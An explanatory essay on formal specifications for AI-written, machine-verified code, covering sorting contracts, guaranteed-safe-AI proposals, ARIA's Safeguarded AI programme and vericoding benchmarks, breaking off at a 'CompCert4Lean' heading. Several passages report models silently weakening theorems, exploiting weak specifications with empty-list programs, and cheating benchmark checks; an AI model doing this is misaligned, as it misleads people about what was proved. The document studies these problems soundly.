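# Human-written specifications for AI-written, formally verified code

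## What a specification, a program and a proof each do

In formal verification, people prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The specification is a precise description of how the program must behave. People write it in a formal language, which has fixed rules of grammar and meaning, so that a machine can process it. The program, or implementation, is the code that runs.

For most of the field's history, people had to write the specification, the program and the proof themselves, and the proof took the most work. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and a proof of around 165,000 lines, according to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London. Large language models have reduced that work. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a researcher who works on verified compilers describes an AI agent that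 wrote a 7,800-line proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand.

When proofs take little effort to produce, people and machines can divide the work in a new way. People write or approve the specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and a small program checks the proof, so nobody has to read the code. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) explains that this is useful because AI agents already generate code faster than people can review it, and if a machine checks the code against a specification, people need to review only the specification.

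### A contract for sorting a list

Take a program that sorts a list of whole numbers. Given 3, 1, 3 it should return 1, 3, 3. Its contract has two clauses. The output must be in order from smallest to largest, and it must be a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring as often as it did before. In Lean, a language in which people write both programs and proofs, the contract takes four lines:

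```lean
def SortContract (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ input : List Nat,
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort input) ∧  -- in order
    List.Perm (sort input) input          -- a rearrangement
```

The first line introduces a property of functions from lists to lists. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up. The sign `∀` means "for every" and `∧` means "and". `List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` holds when no number is larger than any number after it, and `List.Perm` holds when two lists contain the same numbers equally often. *Specifications in Practice*, a set of teaching notes, uses nearly the same definition.

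These lines don't specify how to sort. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a list already in order. Merge sort sorts two halves and interleaves them. Both satisfy the contract. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) builds this independence into its definition of a specification as a logical statement about input and output alone. Everything else is left unconstrained, including speed. The running time of insertion sort grows with the square of the list's length, according to the University of Maryland's *Sorting*, and the contract permits this. Anyone who needs a fast sort has to ask for speed separately.

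Both clauses are postconditions, meaning conditions that the output must satisfy. A precondition is something the program may assume about its input. If an input breaks the precondition, any behaviour is acceptable. The sorting contract has no precondition because it covers every list. The interleaving step of merge sort needs one, since it works only if both of its input lists are already in order. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers mark preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`.

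### How a contract goes wrong

A specification is too weak if a wrong program can satisfy it. If the contract omits its second clause, for example, a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list passes, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives a similar example, in which the program writes 1, 2, 3 and so on into the array. The array is then in order, but the program hasn't sorted the original numbers.

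A specification is too strong if some correct program fails it. Suppose the author keeps both clauses but types `<` instead of `≤`, which requires strictly increasing order. The list 3, 1, 3 has no strictly increasing rearrangement, so insertion sort and every other correct sorting program fail the specification on that list.

*DafnyCert* (2026) shows both faults compactly by representing a specification *S* as a pair (*P*, *Q*). The precondition *P* is true or false of an input *x*, and the postcondition *Q* is true or false of an input *x* and an output *y*. For *x*, the specification allows the set of outputs *A*(*x*) = {*y* : *Q*(*x*, *y*)}. The variants of the sorting contract compare as follows for the input 3, 1, 3.

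| Contract | Allowed outputs for 3, 1, 3 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| In order, and a rearrangement | 1, 3, 3 only | Correct sorting programs pass |
| In order | Every ordered list, the empty one included | Returning the empty list passes |
| A rearrangement | 1, 3, 3 and 3, 1, 3 and 3, 3, 1 | Returning the input unchanged passes |
| Strictly increasing, and a rearrangement | None | Insertion sort fails |

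*DafnyCert* calls a specification strong when it allows exactly one output for every admissible input, weak when it allows several outputs for some input, and vacuous when no input can meet its precondition, so that every program passes. A reader can tell which of these applies from the text of the specification. Whether a specification is *too* weak or *too* strong depends on the intent of the people who commissioned the software. For example, when a program sorts customer records by surname, a stable sort keeps two customers called Smith in the order in which they arrived, while a specification without a stability clause allows either order. That freedom is harmless if nobody cares about the order, but the specification is too weak if another part of the system relies on the arrival order. Adding the clause where nobody needs it makes the specification too strong, because it rules out acceptable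 sorting programs.

Mistakes in practice are usually subtler than a missing line. For example, "the same numbers" can be defined wrongly. One tempting definition is that every number in either list also occurs in the other. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) points out that this works for lists without repeated elements. With repeats, 1, 3 would count as a rearrangement of 3, 1, 3. A contract that combines this definition with the strict ordering rejects insertion sort and accepts a program that silently deletes duplicates.

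Vericoding is the task of generating code together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a specification that was meant to describe a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its key line required that a number be in the result if and only if it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result always satisfies this condition, because no number is in the result or occurs once in it. A model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and the checker accepted the proof. The specification would have ruled out this program if it had separately required that the result contain exactly the numbers in the input and that none of them repeat.

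Preconditions work in the opposite direction. A precondition that assumes too much makes the specification too weak. If the sorting program could assume that its input was already in order, it could return the input unchanged and still meet the specification. A precondition that assumes too little can make the specification too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a study of models that write specifications for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, includes a problem about rectangles. The problem guarantees that all the rectangles, or all but one, share a common point. Two models left this guarantee out of their specifications, so nobody could prove a correct solution correct.

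When a specification is too strong, the proof of a correct program fails, which gives people a reason to look for the fault. When it is too weak, the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* calls weak postconditions particularly dangerous for this reason. In one of its cases, the task called for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but a model's postcondition checked only that the two were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

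### What the proof settles

The familiar way to check a program is to test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. But a sorting program that loses the last element of any list longer than a thousand elements will pass every test on short lists. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that tests check a specification on finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all of them. Donaldson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...".

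A proof covers infinitely many lists by induction. For insertion sort, the argument starts with the empty list, which is in order. The next step is to show that if the program correctly sorts everything after the first number, inserting that number into the sorted remainder keeps it in order. If the number is no larger than the first element of the remainder, it goes in front. Otherwise it goes further back, and the same reasoning applies to a shorter list. A similar argument shows that no number is lost or copied. *Specifications in Practice* writes out both arguments in a few dozen lines of Lean.

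A machine-checked proof is written out in enough detail for a program, the proof checker, to test every step. Lean's proof checker is called the kernel. Because it tests every step, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. If a model submits the empty-list program with a purported proof of the full contract, that proof has to establish that the empty list is a rearrangement of 3, 1, 3. No valid steps lead there, so the kernel rejects it. As Donaldson puts it, a model's inaccuracies can at worst waste time and resources, so long as the checker works correctly and nobody lets the model add an unproved assumption. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) therefore reduces human review to two questions, whether the proof checked and whether the statement is the intended one.

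The checker cannot determine whether a specification states what people wanted, because it only checks the proof against the specification. If the rearrangement clause is missing, the empty-list program has a valid proof. Donaldson counts every definition on which the statement depends as part of the specification, so someone who approves the four lines above must also know what `List.Perm` means. Philipp's system locks each specification after review so that the agents writing the code cannot alter it, but Philipp notes that a wrong specification can be locked too.

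The specification therefore belongs to the trusted base, the things that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. The checker belongs there too. Its developers keep it small so that people can audit it, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, but small programs also have bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July describe a flaw in the kernel that let a malicious author get any statement accepted, including false ones. The release fixed it, and a separately written checker did not share the flaw. Using Verus requires more trust than using Lean. Verus translates the program and its specification into queries for an automated solver named z3 and relies on the solver's answers, so both the translation and the solver have to be right. Philipp notes that z3 has had dozens of bugs that could let a false claim through.

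A proof about a program assumes that the underlying software works correctly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a Lean version of the compression library zlib, which AI agents had written and proved correct. Over 105 million randomised runs exposed no memory errors in the Lean application code, but they did expose one in the runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program depends, and a crash in a file-reading component that nobody had verified. These bugs did not contradict the proofs, which cover only the properties that people choose to state as theorems. One of the library's main theorems is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, and a program that did no compression could satisfy that theorem alone.

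### Who writes and who checks

People and models can share the work on a specification in three ways. In the most conservative, a person writes the specification and a model writes only the program and the proof. The person must be fluent in the formal language, and no second reader checks the specification for mistakes. Donaldson disagrees, from experience, with an old argument that the mathematics of specification is easy enough for any practising engineer.

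Alternatively, a model drafts the specification and a person approves it. Philipp works this way, with agents writing every theory, proof and line of code while a human states the intent and reviews each specification for adequacy. People then don't have to write the specification, but they do have to notice if a clause is missing from a text that looks complete. The draft may also not match the request. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a statement to make it easier to prove.

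The remaining option is for a person to write the specification and a model to look for wrong programs that it would accept. *SpecAgent* (2026) contains a technique that would suit this, although a model writes the specifications there too. The critic considers two calls to the program with the same input and tries to prove, from the contract alone, that the results are equal. The proof fails with only the ordering clause, because one call could return the empty list and the other 1, 3, 3. It succeeds with both clauses. The critic can point to a gap, but in a case like the two Smiths only the person knows whether the gap matters.

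All three leave people to judge whether a formal statement matches what they want. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that this is much less work than checking a proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. They can still be long. Donaldson counts 32,000 lines of proof in CompCert, a verified C compiler, and about 4,000 lines that define the languages involved. A careful reader of the specification would have to understand many of those 4,000. Lahiri regards validating specifications as the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether one is right. If models keep cutting proof work from months to days, the pace of verified software may come to depend on how quickly people can write or approve specifications, and its safety on how well they do so.

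## The proposals and what they ask people to specify

People who want to rely on machine-checked proofs disagree about how much those proofs can cover. Some want to verify ordinary software, such as a compression library or the encryption in a messaging app. Others hope to prove that a powerful AI system will not harm anyone. Both groups expect people to write or approve the specification, which ranges from a few lines about one function to a model of human bodies and societies.

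### Provably safe systems

The most sweeping proposal comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and argue that it will be safe only if it provably meets requirements humans set. They reason that even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false statement or do something provably impossible.

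Their building block is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Chips would run only code that has such a proof. Before a device such as a drone or DNA synthesiser acts, secure hardware would check that it meets formal rules called "provable contracts". Further rules, called meta-contracts, would govern how people create and amend the contracts. A meta-contract might set out a voting procedure, and the highest-level one might encode basic human values.

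Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, generating the code, and generating the proof. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it is complete. In 2023 they regarded generating the code and the proof as the two really hard steps.

That ranking makes sense for their example of an easy specification, which is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A competent engineer could write it by defining access, defining valid credentials and listing the actions open to an attacker. The specification then rules out any sequence of those actions that leads to access without valid credentials. It doesn't cover an employee who reads a password out to a caller posing as the IT department, because that password is valid.

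They contrast this with "don't drive humanity extinct", a requirement they call complex and set aside for later. The highest meta-contract would be hard to specify for the same reason, since someone would have to define basic human values in a formal language.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable AI may find it. This argument assumes that someone has already stated the property formally, so it is a good reason to prove the login property but doesn't help anyone define harm.

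### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a wider family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the seventeen authors. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
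- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

People have to supply or approve a world model as well as a specification. The specification should also express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7.

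| Level | Safety specification | What people write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Ratings |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | Ordinary prose |
| 3 | Limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Formal rules, such as the login rule |
| 4 | Logic, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some concepts | Formal rules that contain learned terms |
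| 5 | Many parts, which AI drafts | Nothing from scratch, but people audit every part |
| 6 | Comprehensive safety properties | Formal rules that take substantial effort |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | A complete account of human wishes |

The scale ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if implemented, not by how feasible they are. Most contracts for ordinary software belong at Level 3. Level 5 resembles Philipp's way of working, in which agents draft the specifications and a person reviews each one.

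The levels for world models run from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the model is a trained simulator that works as a black box. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities, and at Level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification covers every possible world. The sorting contract resembles Level 5, since it applies to every list, regardless of what happens outside the computer.

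Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10. Level 1 is ad hoc testing. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can reduce to zero relative to the world model. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof checker.

### Outputs and outcomes

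Specifying what a program computes means relating inputs to outputs, while specifying harm means relating inputs to outcomes in the world. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both end in a formal statement and a proof.

One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is translating a program from C into Rust. People have to specify that the new program is equivalent to the old one and free of certain kinds of security flaw. They describe the program's surroundings only through preconditions on the input and a list of what an attacker can do. The main requirement involves only things inside the computer. In the notation of the previous section, it is that *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds for every input *x* that satisfies *P*, where *f* is the new program and *Q* is the condition that its result matches the old program's.

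Another of their examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Recommending aspirin for a headache is usually fine for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone who takes blood thinners. The words are the same in both cases, so a rule about the words alone can't distinguish them. The specification has to account for who reads the advice, what they do next and how their body responds. In simplified form, it requires that in every situation *s* that the world model allows, the probability that the chatbot's answer *f*(*x*) leads to an outcome in the set *H* of harmful outcomes is at most the acceptable risk *r*. Someone has to supply *H*, *r* and the world model, which connects advice to outcomes.

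Defining *H* is difficult because people disagree about borderline cases of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from the model. People could also choose something measurable that usually accompanies harm, such as hospital admissions. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A system that optimises for fewer admissions might discourage sick people from going to hospital.

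Some physical requirements are easier to state. People can write rules for a self-driving car as a whole, such as keeping a safe distance, even though it may be impossible to formalise what it means for the car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a rulebook that ranks these rules, along with a smaller set of rules for a backup system to follow in unfamiliar conditions. The rulebook might be short, but the world model would be long because it has to describe other road users, the weather, the road layout and the rest of the car.

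### The dispute over physical harm

Doubts about such proofs are older than either proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted anyone could prove in advance that a practical AGI would never stray far from a formalised goal such as treating humans safely.

Dickson (2024) makes the case in more detail in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, arguing mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while engineers deploy machines in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. That proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software verification would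 leave the other four-fifths.

Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is another problem, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context.

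Martinez Suñe, who defends the agenda, objects to Dickson's claim that it promises a failure rate of zero, pointing out that a safety specification can include probabilities of harm. This is a fair correction, but those probabilities have to come from the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that allows for errors in that model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%, while an ε of one in a thousand gives only about 37%. The guarantee is only as good as the estimate of ε, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify a tiny ε for a model of human behaviour.

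Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, a proof based on it also holds in reality. Engineers can use this idea where physical limits are well known. A model of how people react to advice would have to allow for so many reactions that almost any advice could lead to harm, and the verifier would reject nearly all of it. One commenter on Ammann's piece asks how anyone would build such a model of human psychology.

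Omohundro replied to the DNA example in a comment on the same post. He wrote that the plan had never been for a machine to decide which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would provably refuse all others. This is a sound idea, and it turns a question about harm into an ordinary specification of inputs and outputs. But it is narrower than what the papers propose. *Provably safe systems* describes design software that would synthesise only things that were "provably safe for humans", and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an AI agent that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence is below a set bound. Dickson's objection applies to those proposals but not to the board's list.

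Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans must model the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, an attacker only needs a model good enough to find one harmful plan, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. Dickson adds that help from such capable AI would probably arrive too late. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough to support a guarantee.

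In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. In a later comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the main paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, would test the agenda.

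### ARIA's programme

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59m. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which would check each output against a specification before it took effect.

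In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for it into tools for modelling and verification. It later dropped a planned round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Existing cyber-physical projects continue until their scheduled end.

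Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. In a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA then invited applications, due by 1 July 2026, from teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

These changes postpone the test the defender had promised. ARIA attributes them to the pace of AI progress and doesn't say that specifying physical safety proved impossible. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For now, the programme's new funding is going to software, where specifications are easier to write.

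The thesis gives specifications a larger place than before. As machines take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds work on three tasks:

- helping people and AI write specifications together
- helping stakeholders say what they want, even when the knowledge is tacit or spread across several groups
- helping people audit the result by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions

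A separate strand is about how groups with different preferences can agree on acceptable risks. One of ARIA's existing projects illustrates the effort involved. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

### The narrower proposal for ordinary software

Other advocates want to verify software without claiming to prevent harm in general. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Kleppmann says verification is rare because it is expensive. Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, or about half a day of work per line of code, and for most software the bugs cost less than the proofs would. If AI makes proofs cheap, the challenge moves to the specification, because people must know whether the proved properties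 are the ones they care about.

Kleppmann calls writing a specification "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand. That is true of a kernel like seL4, and it shows that verification would take less human work once people no longer had to write the proofs. It doesn't show that people could write specifications as fast as AI writes code. Kleppmann also expects AI to help translate between formal and natural language, and thinks the risk of losing some subtleties is manageable.

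De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, reaches a similar conclusion. De Moura, who created Lean, writes: "Verification, testing, and specification have always been the bottleneck, not implementation." Of these, De Moura seems to see proof as the main obstacle, adding that good engineers know what they want to build but lack the resources to prove it correct. Lahiri, by contrast, sees validating specifications as the central bottleneck. De Moura expects specification to become the core engineering discipline as AI takes over implementation, and considers it easier than writing optimised code.

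De Moura also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For example, people could write insertion sort and let an AI write a faster sort and prove that both always give the same result. People would then read a short program instead of logical formulas. But the fast program has to match the slow one's output in every detail, including details nobody asked for. When sorting customers by surname, insertion sort as usually written keeps two customers called Smith in their original order, so the fast program would have to do so too.

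In de Moura's view, trying to prove a property also exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof gets stuck. It doesn't expose a requirement that everyone has forgotten, because nobody tries to prove it. Someone who approves a theorem in a hurry could also miss a limit stated in it. For example, the main theorem about the Lean version of zlib covers only data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (one gibibyte), a limit the AI agent chose because it made the proof easier.

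Tegmark now works on this narrower task too. The Beneficial AI Foundation is running a project called Signal Shot to verify software used by the messaging service Signal. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) says that people write the specifications and coding agents can write the proofs. One example is a function from a cryptographic library that stores a large number in five 64-bit pieces. Its specification has no precondition and three postconditions: each piece of the output must stay within a bound, the whole output must stay within a bound, and the output must leave the same remainder as the input when divided by a fixed number *p*.

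To show that messages stay private, the project needs not only these conditions but also a specification of the messaging protocol, a model of what an attacker can do and a statement of the security properties. A later stage has to connect the protocol to the individual functions. This work is demanding, but none of it requires a theory of human health or behaviour.

### Which objections apply to software

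Dickson's arguments about viruses, brains and misinformation therefore have little bearing on a sorting program or a cryptographic function. The point that proofs apply only to symbols does matter, because software runs on physical machines. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. De Moura gives the example of an encryption program that always returns the right result but takes slightly longer with some secret keys, which lets an observer learn about the key. To prevent this, people have to specify that neither the sequence of instructions the program runs nor its pattern of memory access depends on the key. The proof also has to rest on an accurate model of the processor, which is difficult to build, but much easier than a model of a patient.

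Goodhart's law applies fully to software. The program that returned an empty list for every input met its specification but was useless. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications may need to be highly accurate when an AI system is good at optimising and planning. They suggest using AI to criticise draft specifications and to find cases where two drafts give different answers, so that people can decide which answer they want.

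People also have to agree on what counts as correct. De Moura notes that specifications for medical devices and voting systems encode values, and argues that making them formal and public at least lets others examine those values. For an insulin pump, engineers can specify that it never delivers more than a set dose in an hour, and an AI can prove that the program obeys this limit. The proof doesn't show that the dose is safe for a particular patient. A doctor has to decide that before anyone can write the number into the specification.

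## Handing a fixed specification to an AI and accepting the result

Once people have settled on a specification, such as the insulin pump's dose limit, they can give it to an AI agent to write the program and the proof. The agent revises both until the verifier accepts them. People then have to make sure that the agent proved what they asked for.

### The generate-and-check loop

The work usually goes as follows.

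1. People freeze the specification. They fix the types of the function's input and output, its preconditions and postconditions, and every definition these use. They leave gaps for the program and the proof.
2. The agent fills the gaps.
3. A script puts the agent's text into a clean copy of the frozen file and runs the verifier.
4. If the verifier rejects the file, the script sends the error messages to the agent, which revises the program, the proof or both.
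5. The loop ends when the verifier accepts the file and the script finds no cheating, or when the agent runs out of attempts.

*A benchmark for vericoding* used this procedure with five attempts for most tasks. Later studies allow many more.

An AI agent writing proofs relies heavily on error messages. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an agent that got about halfway through formalising an old research paper in Lean in 2025. It built the project, read the errors, tried a fix and built again, and after several rounds the proof was often correct. Sometimes it got stuck and kept trying the same failed idea. More rarely, it misunderstood a concept in a way that caused no error, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and relied on those comments later. The author thinks the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. The agent also wrote the definitions, which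 made up more than 60% of the Lean code, so nothing stopped a misunderstanding from ending up in a definition.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which people supplied both the specification and the program, and the agent wrote only the proof. The program reverses the digits of a number, so 123 becomes 321, and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. It keeps a pair of numbers, the digits left to process and the result so far. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), then (0, 321).

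To prove this loop correct, the agent needed an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Let *R* be the answer the specification requires. The agent's invariant was that continuing from the current pair by the specification's rule gives *R*. This holds at the start and each pass preserves it, so when no digits are left, the result so far must be *R*. Claude Opus 5.5 needed three official checks, about two minutes and about 150 lines of Lean.

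When the agent also writes the program, its choice of program affects how hard the proof is. To find the largest number in a list, one program compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof follows the same pattern. Another goes through the list and stores the largest number so far. Its proof needs an extra statement about every possible starting value, which the specification doesn't contain. An agent that commits to the second program may discover this only after several failed proofs. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore had models plan the program and the proof together. Across four models and three benchmarks, the models solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks this way than with the better of two ordinary methods.

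Sometimes the agent fails because the specification is impossible to meet. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) lets agents submit a machine-checked proof that no program can satisfy a specification, or that the reference program violates it. During the benchmark's construction, these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

### Success rates since September 2025

The vericoding benchmark appeared in September 2025 with 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Its makers took tasks from verification benchmarks, ordinary programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries such as NumPy. They deleted the existing programs and proofs, and generated formal specifications for tasks that had only prose or ordinary code. Language models then translated many specifications from one language into another. After compiling the tasks and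 checking their quality, the makers kept 10,868 for their experiments.

At least one of nine models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model for each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. The Lean figures leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. Even so, the makers inspected a sample of solved tasks across the three languages and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) later used only 423 of the 6,368 usable Lean tasks and excluded six collections because of their specifications.

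The three success rates are also hard to compare because the tasks differ between languages. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) fixed this by having experts write the same contract in all three languages for each of 77 textbook algorithms. Many are hard to verify because the proof has to cover a whole data structure, such as a tree that must stay balanced after every insertion. With 15 rounds of repair, Gemini-3 Flash solved 40% of the tasks in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean. With 8 rounds, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43%, 12% and 12%.

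These scores count only solutions that passed a second test, in which a language model judged whether the program used the requested algorithm. Without that test, Gemini's Dafny score would have been 56%. Some of the rejected solutions cheated, and others used a simpler algorithm, such as union-find (a method of tracking which items belong to the same group) without the step that makes it fast. The simpler programs did satisfy their contracts, which didn't require speed, though Zhao and colleagues treat them as gaming.

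Verina is a set of 189 Lean tasks that each supply a precondition and a postcondition. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues asked models to write each program and gave them up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 on 19%. On more than half of the tasks, the program passed every test but the model could not prove it either correct or incorrect. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that a different verification method raised scores on Verina from 15% to 55% at small budgets, although those scores also count proofs that a program is incorrect.

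In May, Logical Intelligence (2026), which develops a proof agent called Aleph, announced a score of 100% on Verina. The company says Verina's creators confirmed the result, but its press release gives no method or cost. The score also depends on the quality of the specifications, because a proof that a program meets a faulty specification still counts as a success. According to Zhao and colleagues, another company, Harmonic, found errors in 10% of Verina's specifications.

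*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures only proof writing. It supplies the code and the theorem statements for 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, including verified compilers. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, proved 41% of them when given only the relevant parts of the project and 35% when given the whole project. On an easier subset of 100 theorems, it proved 65%, and Harmonic's Aristotle proved 69%.

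Companies have since reported much higher scores on that subset. Logical Intelligence announced 94% in May. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, proved 93 to 100 of the 100 theorems without special tools. Lwin works at Astrio Labs, and these are the company's own measurements. Lwin did not test the other 400 theorems, so it's unclear whether agents would do as well on them.

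Results on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 programming problems in Rust, show a similar jump. The VeriContest paper reported in May 2026 that the best model proved 14% of the problems in Verus on its first attempt. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, which makes the verifier they used, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from the problems. The run took 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof.

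The two results come from different set-ups. The company's agents worked in Lean and had up to 40 official checks for each theorem. But when the company reran the benchmark's own Verus test on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, Opus 5.5 failed on only one, so the change of set-up probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

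Serbanuta and colleagues also had to restate every specification for their own tool, which could have changed what the specifications meant. They ran 658 of the restated specifications against the benchmark's test suites and found no faults. Of 178 others that the tests couldn't check, they reviewed only a sample of 40.

Larger projects are still difficult. Ye and colleagues built 43 projects from real code and wrote or translated 2,705 specifications for them. A project counts as solved only if an agent writes the code and proves every specification. The best agent solved 27 projects, and 10 were not solved by any agent they tested. Agents often failed on properties that involved several parts of a project at once. They tried to prove each specification separately when they needed to build a shared set of intermediate results.

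The agents' tasks in these tests differ as follows.

| Test | Specification | Program | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark | Supplied | AI writes it | AI writes it |
| AlgoVeri | Supplied | AI writes it | AI writes it |
| Verina, as Amrollahi and colleagues used it | Supplied | AI writes it | AI writes it |
| VeriSoftBench | Supplied | Supplied | AI writes it |
| VeriContest, proof task | Supplied | Supplied | AI writes it |
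| Vero, main task | Supplied | AI writes it | AI writes it |
| CompCert4Lean | AI translates an existing one | AI translates an existing one | AI rebuilds it |

### CompCert4Lean

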